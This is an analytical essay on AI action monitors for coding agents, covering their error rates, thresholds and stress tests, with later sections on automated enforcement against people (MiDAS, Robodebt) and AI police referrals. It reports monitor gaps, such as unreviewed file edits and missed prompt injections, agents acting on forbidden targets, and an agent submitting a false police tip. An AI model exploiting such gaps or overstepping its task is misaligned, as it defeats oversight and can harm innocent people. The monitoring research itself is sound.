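An owner who wants a guardian to block actions needs to know how often it stops permitted work (the false positive rate) and how often it misses violations (the false negative rate). The false positive rate is easier to measure, because any log of ordinary work contains thousands of permitted actions. Violations are rare, so testers estimate the false negative rate from a few real ones or many invented ones. For one guardian, Claude Code's auto mode, published false negative rates range from about 6% to 81%, mostly because testers chose and counted the violations differently.

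### What the makers measured

Anthropic tested auto mode on three collections. One held 10,000 tool calls from its employees' actual work. Another held 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or which came to light afterwards. The last held 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. Anthropic reports the errors of the guardian's quick first pass and of both passes together:

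| Collection | Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removed about 95% of the false alarms, and the price was a higher miss rate.

The 0.4% rate is more reliable than the 17% rate. It represents about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% rate represents about 9 misses in 52 actions, with an interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 220 such actions to narrow that to five percentage points either way. The 52 also include only dangerous actions that somebody noticed, and a guardian could well miss more of those that nobody noticed.

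Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall on injections fell to 90.2% when they added ones that delete or tamper with data, though they thought most of the extra misses were not serious. On the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark, recall was 96.1%. That benchmark counts a trajectory as caught if the guardian rejects any action in it, so the guardian gets several chances.

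To measure false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had approved by hand, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. Since people approve nearly everything, some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals. The company also reports an approval rate of 99.93%, but that rate counts every action in the sessions, including the large majority that stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. A buyer comparing products needs to know which actions each maker counted.

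Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products in July 2026. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. The Claude result shows little about auto mode, because a test measures the guardian only if the agent attempts violations, and only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the Claude models without a guardian. Against unguarded GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

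### Rare violations and many alarms

An error rate doesn't tell the owner what a working day will look like, because that also depends on the base rate, or how common violations are. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Anthropic's rates then give these results:

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught, out of 10 | About 9 | About 8 |
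| Safe actions blocked, out of 9,990 | About 850 | About 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

The last row is the guardian's precision, and it follows from a short formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

For both passes, precision is 0.00083 / (0.00083 + 0.0040), or 17%. Five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though the guardian wrongly stops only one safe action in 250. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same guardian would be right in about two thirds of its blocks. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and dangerous actions, it would be right more than 99% of the time. Precision measured on a balanced test is therefore a poor predictor of precision in use. The owner needs to estimate the base rate by having someone read a random sample of the real log.

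False alarms multiply when a guardian checks many rules separately. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 commercial models that return a probability for each rule. When the rules were one-sentence definitions, the eight best models wrongly flagged 1.2% to 2.7% of the rule checks that should have passed. But each action faced 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt it, so these models interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. If the errors were independent, a rate of 2.5% per rule would interrupt

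1 − 0.975²³ = 44%

of them. Jev, a model with about that rate, interrupted 31%, fewer than the formula gives because its errors tended to fall on the same actions.

Beno then added examples and counterexamples to each rule. Jev's recall rose from 89% to 98%, and the harmless actions it interrupted fell from 77 to 12 out of 252. Improving the rule text should come before adjusting the threshold, because it can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. Beno works for a company that sells such a guardian, and language models wrote and labelled the test cases, so the absolute rates may overstate the models' accuracy. The comparison between the two sets of rule texts is more reliable, because the same models judged the same actions both times.

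### Deriving the threshold

The threshold should depend on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is a violation, *B* the cost of a wrongful block and *M* the cost of a missed violation. Blocking does damage only if the action was permitted, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Allowing does damage only if the action was a violation, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. The guardian should block when allowing costs more, that is, when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*. Rearranged, this becomes:

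block when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If a wrongful block delays the agent by a minute while it finds another route, and a miss takes ten hours to repair, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 600), or about a 0.17% chance of harm. The guardian should then block some actions that are almost certainly harmless. For example, a 1-in-500 chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of 1.2 minutes, which is more than the minute lost to a block.

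The same rule determines when auto mode's second pass is worth having. In the example of 10,000 actions, the second pass clears about 809 safe actions and 1 dangerous one that the first pass had flagged. An action in that group has a 0.13% chance of being dangerous, so clearing the group is right only if a miss does less than about 780 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The second pass is therefore well worth having for edits that an engineer can redo in a morning, but the first pass alone would be better for a customer database without a backup. The owner should set a lower threshold for actions that nobody can reverse, rather than use one threshold for all actions. The figure of 780 is rough, since it depends on a miss rate from 52 cases.

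A wrongful block can also do more harm than delaying the work, because people who get too many interruptions turn the protection off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. An owner who considers only the time lost to retries will set the threshold too low and may end up with no guardian.

The rule requires a true probability, and a guard model's score often isn't one. If half the cases in the model's tuning data were violations, a score of 0.9 may mean odds of 9 to 1 on that data that an action is a violation. If only one action in 1,000 is a violation in real use, the odds fall to 9 × 1/999, so the probability is about 0.9%. That is still above the threshold of 0.17%, but it would be below the threshold if a miss were only 100 times as bad as a block. The builder can correct for this by running the guardian on real traffic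 without letting it block anything, having people label a sample from each band of scores, and counting the violations in each band.

### Human reviewers on the same commands

The guardian can also ask a person, but this makes sense only if people stop violations when asked. In a relevant study from August 2026, Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into each of 1,053 testers' sessions. A research vendor had hired the testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command.

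The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the guardian blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the guardian blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the guardian had allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Guardian blocked | Guardian allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
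| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the guardian let through, human reviewers stopped only 6, or 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the guardian's, so these commands were evidently harder for people too. Adding these reviewers behind the guardian would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In long sessions, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, while the guardian's rate stayed flat. The kind of question also matters. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A guardian that escalates rarely, and asks about something a person can judge, could get better answers than the study suggests.

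The cost rule can also cover asking a person. If a question takes time *A* and the person stops a violation with probability *h*, asking beats allowing when *p* × *h* × *M* > *A*, where *p* is the probability of a violation and *M* is the loss from a miss. If a question takes half a minute and a miss counts as ten hours, asking is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.6% with reviewers like the testers, or above 0.1% with a reviewer who stops nine violations in ten.

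The study has limits beyond the mock environment and Anthropic's commercial interest. It did not compare how often the testers and the guardian stopped safe commands. A guardian that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% has to be read together with the 0.4% false positive rate, which comes from other data. The dangerous commands were also blatant and, since the software swapped them in, presumably not based on anything the user had asked for. They therefore tested whether the guardian could recognise danger, which is the easier half of its work.

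Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating the harm in each and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The guardian may not explain the whole difference, because users choose their own mode and those with riskier work may prefer manual approval.

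### The stress test that found 81% missed

An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, each for one of four routine chores: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services or deleting stored files. Each chore had 32 requests, covering every combination of four levels of vagueness, four levels of target breadth and two levels of risk. A clear request was "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", and a vague one was "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each request had an answer key listing the targets the agent was allowed to act on.

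The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, made 253 attempts to change something. Claude Opus compared each with the key, and a person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44. By this count 142 actions touched something off limits, and 115 of them went through. The result depends on which actions one counts:

| Actions counted | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
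| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the guardian reviewed | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Auto mode exempts edits in the project folder from review, and in this test that folder also held the files that recorded the state of the jobs, services and stored data. When the agent could not find the proper command for deleting stored data, it often edited those files directly. These edits account for 49 of the 78 misses on that chore.

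The 81% figure measures what a user of the whole product would have experienced in that environment, while the 70% figure measures the guardian's judgement. The simulation accounts for part of the difference, because deleting a line from a text file doesn't usually delete anything in a company's cloud storage. But some companies manage their servers through files in a project folder, and for them the exemption is a real weakness.

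The remaining difference, between 70% and Anthropic's 17%, comes from the test cases. Anthropic collected actions that had seemed wrong to someone. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets with nearly identical names side by side, and often left the boundary between them vague. They say the two figures are not comparable. The false alarm rates also suggest that the cases differ, since 32% of the safe actions reviewed in their test were blocked, compared with 0.4% in ordinary traffic.

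In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The guardian in Claude Code approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), the one in Codex 78 of 84 (93%), and the one in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, 28 of 35 (80%). For this test, the Codex guardian also checked commands inside the sandbox, which it normally ignores. Each guardian reviewed its own agent's actions, so the percentages can't be used to rank the products.

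Yang and colleagues then asked what information a guardian would have needed to judge each case correctly. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention owners. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the guardian approved.

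Anthropic instructs its guardian to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says so. This suggests that the test is fair, even though no reader could know the rule. By that standard, the guardian should have stopped the deletion, but it would also have had to stop many permitted deletions that looked the same. Claude Code's guardian blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, while Codex's blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones. The guardians hardly distinguished the two groups, and no threshold can separate actions that look alike to the guardian. The right response to such a request is to ask the user whose files they mean.

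A single test run is also unreliable. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's guardian three times on the same 24 forbidden actions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, or between 42% and 67%. Testers should run each case several times and report the spread.

The miss rate at any particular company depends on how often its users leave the boundary unstated and how close forbidden targets are to permitted ones, so it will be neither 17% nor 81%. A company can measure its own rate by collecting the requests its staff type, pairing permitted actions with similar forbidden ones, and having the people responsible for the systems write the answer key.

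### Accepting weak evidence of consent

The ambiguous requests are an extreme form of the most common error in Anthropic's own collection, in which the guardian identifies the danger but wrongly treats something the user said as permission. In Anthropic's example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent attempts a force-push, which would overwrite shared history, and the guardian treats the request as permission for this. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the guardian treated that as standing permission. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the guardian's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

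Stating the permission precisely works better. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. They then resubmitted the recorded actions to the same guardians:

| Guardian | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
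| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, as they did when Beno clarified the rules. The sentence helped the agents even more. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed a forbidden action. These sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, whereas a hurried user will leave things out. A company can put limits that always apply, such as "only your own files" or "never the live system", into a permanent policy so that nobody has to remember them.

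Even when the scope is stated, the guardian needs information about what each command targets. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier lookup. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving ten model set-ups the same instructions. When the scope was stated, the set-ups missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations with the lookups hidden and 4% with them visible. The owner's name is useful only if the guardian can also tell whether that owner's jobs are off limits, and without a stated scope, adding the lookups did not reduce misses overall.

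Codex's reviewer also made a mistake that better information did not fix. It rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it correctly rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of the 16 approvals, it mentioned in its reasons that the action was reversible, limited or small. CourtGuard has the same flaw because it adds a danger score to a breach score. If the policy forbids an action, a low risk rating should not make it permitted, and the safest place to enforce that rule is in the software that turns the ratings into a verdict.

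A stronger model is not a reliable fix either. On the original requests, more capable models from the same makers missed about as many forbidden actions in Codex and Qwen Code as the models they replaced. In Claude Code, replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but Opus refused to answer in every one of the 197 cases that reached the second pass, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. Testers should count refusals and crashes separately from verdicts, because otherwise a guardian that isn't working can appear to be strict.

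### Harm that the command does not show

Sometimes it is clear what the user has permitted but not what a command will do. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild, and the agent may run the project's standard cleaning command. A file in the project determines what that command deletes, which may be temporary files or the source code and its entire history.

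*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests guardians on this problem with 102 dangerous tasks, in which a tool that the user wants to run secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A guardian that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two versions apart, so it can prevent the harm only by blocking safe work too.

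With no guardian, 72% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode reduced this to 63% and blocked 4% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a different guard model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures reflect auto mode's design more than the product itself. A stricter guardian that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 18%, but it blocked 62% of the safe twins.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox without network access, gives the guardian a short report of what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. Harm fell to 8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of the twins. The sandbox added about half a second to each command that the guardian allowed. The method suits commands that change local files. It can't rehearse the e-mail to the delivery company, because nobody can reverse an e-mail. Malicious code might also detect the sandbox and do nothing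 harmful until later.

Safe twins are useful in any test of a guardian. Without them, the stricter guardian in this experiment would have looked much better than auto mode.

### Missing what the agent failed to do

All these tests check for forbidden actions but not for unmet obligations, as when an agent copies a secret key to finish a job and never deletes the copy. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined programming tasks in which an agent running on GLM-5.3 got the software working. A language model classified 57% of these runs as omitting a necessary safety step and 30% as containing a forbidden action.

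In October 2026 they published ObligationBench, a test of whether guard models notice such omissions. They sampled 1,000 tasks from three existing programming benchmarks, ran agents based on four different models, and kept 5,684 trajectories. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out those that seemed to contain an unmet obligation and listed what was missing. For each of these tasks, they repeated the run until they had a trajectory with nothing missing. Two experienced software engineers then checked the candidates independently. The engineers agreed on the complete list in 82% of cases, discussed the rest, and discarded the ambiguous ones. The final test has 120 trajectories with a total of 339 unmet obligations and 120 with none.

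The guard model reads the task and the whole trajectory and has to name every missing step:

| Model | Obligations found | Complete and correct lists | False alarms on trajectories with nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 9% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 1% | 27% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 6% | 1% | 17% |
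| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ObligationGuard | 58% | 22% | 11% |

The best existing model found just under half of the obligations. The ready-made guard models did far worse, and Llama Guard 3 never reported an omission. Its makers trained it to recognise harmful content, so an omission gives it nothing to detect.

Omissions were harder to find when they began early in the trajectory. Across five general models, recall was 43% when the agent stopped within four actions of incurring its first obligation, and 25% when it took more than sixteen further actions. Recall also fell from 58% in trajectories with one unmet obligation to 24% in those with five. A guardian of this kind is therefore weakest on long, complicated tasks, which are also the tasks people most want to leave to an agent.

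Feng, Zhang and colleagues trained ObligationGuard from Qwen3-8B on 40,000 invented trajectories. For each one, GPT-5.6 Sol decided which obligations would remain unmet, then wrote a trajectory to fit. Training almost quadrupled the model's recall, from 15% to 58%. Part of its lead over the other models may come from sharing GPT-5.6 Sol's assumptions, because GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the answer key and decided whether each answer matched it. The engineers' corrections limit this problem, as does a human check of 400 matches, which agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol 95% of the time.

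A trial with a working agent is better evidence that the training helped. On 186 programming tasks, the agent received the guard model's list of omissions when it first tried to stop, and could then continue working. Without help, 12 of its solutions worked and passed the safety tests. A plain reminder to recheck for safety problems raised this to 15, guidance from Claude Opus 4.8 to 23, and guidance from ObligationGuard to 28. The number of working solutions hardly changed. In one task, the agent had added a "Remember me" option to a website's login without making the server reject expired sessions. ObligationGuard's list included the missing check, and the agent added it.

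Even with this help, 85% of the tasks ended without a solution that was both working and safe. ObligationBench is also unusually hard for guardians because nobody had written the obligations down. The model had to infer what a careful engineer would do and then detect that the agent had not done it. Most of that difficulty disappears when a policy states the duty, the deadline and the record that would prove compliance. Ordinary software can then search the log for the deletion of the key and prevent the agent from finishing until it appears, leaving the guard model to look for unwritten duties.

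## Using a guardian to watch people

A person whom a guardian wrongly accuses may lose wages, a job or their liberty, whereas a software agent that is wrongly blocked is usually delayed by a minute. Suppose the online shop also uses its guardian to monitor its human support staff, and an employee sends a customer's file to a delivery company that is not on the approved list. The guardian can apply the same policy and reach the same verdict as it would for an agent, but the shop has duties to the employee that it does not have to an agent.

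One duty is to respect people's privacy. An agent's trajectory mostly contains its work, but an employee's mailbox may also contain messages to her doctor or union. A guardian that reads the whole mailbox to find one kind of breach also reads those messages. Etzioni and Etzioni compare this to police "fishing expeditions", in which officers use a search for one thing to look for any wrongdoing. American warrants help prevent this by stating what the police are looking for, and limiting the guardian's information can protect employees in the same way.

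The employee also needs to know why she was accused and to have somewhere to appeal. Software records nearly everything an agent does, but the record of a person's conduct has gaps that often only that person can fill. For example, a manager may have approved the delivery company by phone. The employee can't know that the call matters unless the shop tells her which rule she is accused of breaking. Someone also has to hear her appeal for the shop to learn that its guardian was wrong.

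The harm from a false accusation also raises the threshold, which depends on how bad each of the two errors is relative to the other. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a false accusation ten times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 10/11, or 91%, compared with 0.17% for the agent that loses only a minute. The shop could reasonably hold the employee's e-mail on slight suspicion and ask her about it, but it would need far better evidence to discipline her.

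### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find people who had drawn benefits while earning wages. The system compared the income claimants reported each week with the pay employers reported each quarter. To match the two, one of its rules spread the quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. If a carpenter earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost his job, and truthfully reported no income after that, the rule would make him appear to have hidden $500 a week.

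When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If claimants didn't reply within ten days, the system could decide that they had committed deliberate fraud, without any human involvement. The agency then demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could seize tax refunds and part of people's wages. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to give the accused proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

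The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed the 22,427 cases then known to have had no human involvement and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, but that rate doesn't apply to all the flags. Open Minds gives an error rate of 92%, based on appeals in which officials upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so that rate doesn't apply to all cases either.

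By the time the agency finished a wider review in 2017, it had reversed about 85% of the 40,195 findings that the system made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which a person played some part. Human involvement evidently helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with that involvement, the error rate was higher than any court would tolerate. These percentages are shares of accusations, so they don't show what share of honest claimants the system accused.

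According to Bridge Michigan, the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, and many of them had to pay restitution. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and a $20 million settlement in 2022. It also hired the consultancy Deloitte for $78 million to replace the system.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made almost the same arithmetic mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave annual income. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

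This works for someone with a steady wage but not for people with irregular hours. The expert witness Peter Whiteford explained in The Conversation that it fails especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student might earn A$20,800 between July and January, start a course in February and truthfully report no income while on benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$800 for each fortnight she was on benefits, and the department would calculate a debt.

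Staff had previously treated a mismatch with tax data as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If the recipient couldn't, the department used the average as evidence.

Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Not everyone paid, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and to another A$475 million in 2025. The royal commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal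 Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Nobody has published an error rate comparable to Michigan's. The ruling was against the method, so a debt based only on averaging had no legal basis, even if the person owed something.

Some people won appeals against their debts, but the department kept using income averaging, the rule that had produced them. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected the method while the scheme was running, and that several official inquiries also failed to stop the scheme.

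### Which faults a better guardian would fix

Both systems were much simpler than today's guard models. They applied fixed formulas to database entries and could not make sense of a letter in which a claimant explained what had happened. The faults can be sorted by where they arose:

| Fault | MiDAS | Robodebt | Would a capable guard model fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A mismatch counted as deliberate fraud | An average counted as actual income, which the law did not allow | Only if the owner lets the model question the rule |
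| Data | Quarterly pay, weekly claims | Yearly pay, fortnightly benefits | Partly, if it can obtain payslips or read explanations |
| Threshold | An unanswered questionnaire was enough | An unexplained mismatch was enough | No, because the owner decides how much evidence is enough |
| Human review | None in most cases, and weak in the rest | Staff no longer checked the facts before raising a debt | No, because the owner decides who reviews what |

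A guard model would have removed many of the errors in the data row. It could infer from a note saying "I was laid off on 14 August" that all the carpenter's pay came before that date. It could also generate a follow-up question in plain language. But it could not have worked out the carpenter's weekly income from the quarterly total alone, and a model's guess would be no better than the formula.

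The other faults came from decisions by officials, who could make the same decisions with a better model. In Australia, a guard model might have added one more warning to those officials already had. The New Daily reports evidence to the royal commission that bureaucrats ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality.

Better models could make it harder to find every case affected by the same mistake. Anyone with a calculator could show that averaging was wrong, and one example exposed the fault in every similar case. A guard model's mistakes vary from case to case, and each comes with a fluent explanation, so a tribunal that overturns one verdict may not realise that the model made the same mistake in many others. The owner should therefore store the reasons for every accusation in a searchable form and, when an appeal succeeds, suspend all accusations that rest on the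 same reasoning until someone has checked them.

Michigan's 44% is also a reason to be careful about what counts as human review. A reviewer who sees only the mismatch and the missing reply is working from the same evidence the machine used and will usually reach the same conclusion. Reviewers need time and authority to get new evidence, starting with a call to the accused.

### The argument over near-perfect enforcement

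A guardian that made almost no mistakes could detect nearly every breach of a rule. Whether that would be desirable is a separate dispute.

Supporters of near-perfect enforcement first argue that it treats people equally. When police catch only a few offenders, they choose whom to stop, and prejudice can influence the choice, whereas a speed camera records every car that passes. Opponents reply that someone still decides where to put the camera. Michigan used its system to check unemployed people, and Australia used its system to check welfare recipients. A government may be able to check every dollar a claimant declares while nobody examines a tax evader in the same city. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to watch the tax evader too, but that commits them to much more monitoring.

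The other main argument is deterrence. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, so a state that caught every speeding driver could manage with very small fines. But legislators set today's penalties expecting most offenders to get away. A penalty of four times the overpayment may make sense if the state catches one cheat in five. Michigan attached that penalty to an automatic process and applied it to tens of thousands of people. Anyone who automates detection should therefore ask the legislature to lower the penalties at the same time.

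Etzioni and Etzioni observe that civil societies do not seek full enforcement of their laws, because most citizens commit an offence at some point and many commit quite a few, such as smoking a joint or failing to pay gift tax on large sums spent on their children. When programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit, their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would.

Supporters reply that if everybody breaks a law, the legislature should change it. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. This is a good answer for speed limits, which affect most voters, but a poor one for laws that burden a small or unpopular group. Several American states punished sex between men until the Supreme Court struck down those laws in 2003. If the states had punished every breach, few couples could have lived openly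 enough to change their neighbours' minds.

Disobeying a rule can sometimes do immediate good. Etzioni and Etzioni describe passengers in a driverless car who want to exceed the speed limit on the way to a hospital, or to stop for people trapped in a burning vehicle. They consider the objections that drunk or angry people would abuse an override, and that cars which coordinate their movements are safer without individual exceptions. They answer that free societies mostly let people control their own tools and punish misuse afterwards. Their compromise is a car that accepts overrides but pulls over if the person then drives dangerously.

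The compromise seems right for cars, but it has a drawback that they do not discuss. Whoever writes the guardian's policy now has the discretion to decide which breaches it accepts. Unlike a police officer's judgment, that policy applies in every car, so a mistake about what counts as an emergency affects all drivers.

Opponents also fear that monitoring discourages lawful behaviour. People who know that a guardian reads what they type may avoid dark jokes, angry drafts and searches about illnesses, because they cannot tell what it will flag. Supporters reply that vague and unpredictable enforcement frightens people more than a published rule that a machine applies consistently. This is fair, but only if the rule is precise. A driver doing 45 has little to fear from a speed limit of 50, but nobody knows how much a private joke can sound like a threat before the guardian flags it.

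On balance, the objections are much stronger against automatic punishment than against automatic detection. A car that beeps whenever the driver speeds can remind everyone equally without issuing a ticket, reporting a name or storing a record. A builder can get many of the benefits of consistent checking by having the guardian warn the person first, delete the record soon afterwards, and report only serious harm. Etzioni and Etzioni likewise wanted laws requiring data from cameras and toll booths to be erased automatically after a short time, except after events such as a terrorist attack.

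### The false tip in Philadelphia

The most serious thing a guardian could do to a person is report them to the police. An AI system can send police a false tip by accident, as happened in July 2026. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

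The incident is relevant to a guardian's powers because any agent with a web browser can reach a police tip form, and this one submitted a form it should not have submitted. It doesn't show how accurately a guardian would report crimes, since the model was not a guardian and was not monitoring anyone. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. But the police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks after the submission. If the tip had named a suspect and passed the spam filter, detectives could have spent that time investigating an innocent person.

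A builder should use fixed software rules to block a guardian from accessing police websites, emergency numbers and regulators' forms. The guardian can prepare a report and pass it to a named person, who checks the evidence and decides whether to send it.

### How AI companies refer users to the police

OpenAI and Anthropic leave that decision to people. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag conversations that may involve violence. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators then assess the most worrying cases using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user does not need to have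 stated a target, a means and a time.

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it didn't say how many led to charges, how many were groundless, or how the number compared with earlier quarters.

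The dispute over reporting too little centres on Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. According to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed eight people there and then herself on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended calling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account, but she opened a second one, which the company found only after the shooting.

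Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The company had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. It had since loosened its criteria and would have referred the account under the new ones. The automated detector had therefore worked. The miss came from the threshold people applied to its output and from the failure to recognise the same user on a second account.

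Victims' families sued in April, and 30 more people who were present at the shooting sued in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety staff. OpenAI denies this and says public relations played no part. Outsiders can't check which account is right. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them.

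Other cases raise the worry that companies report too much. Rijo describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which informed Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversation. If so, that is a serious flaw, because a message that looks like a plan may be an answer to something the chatbot asked.

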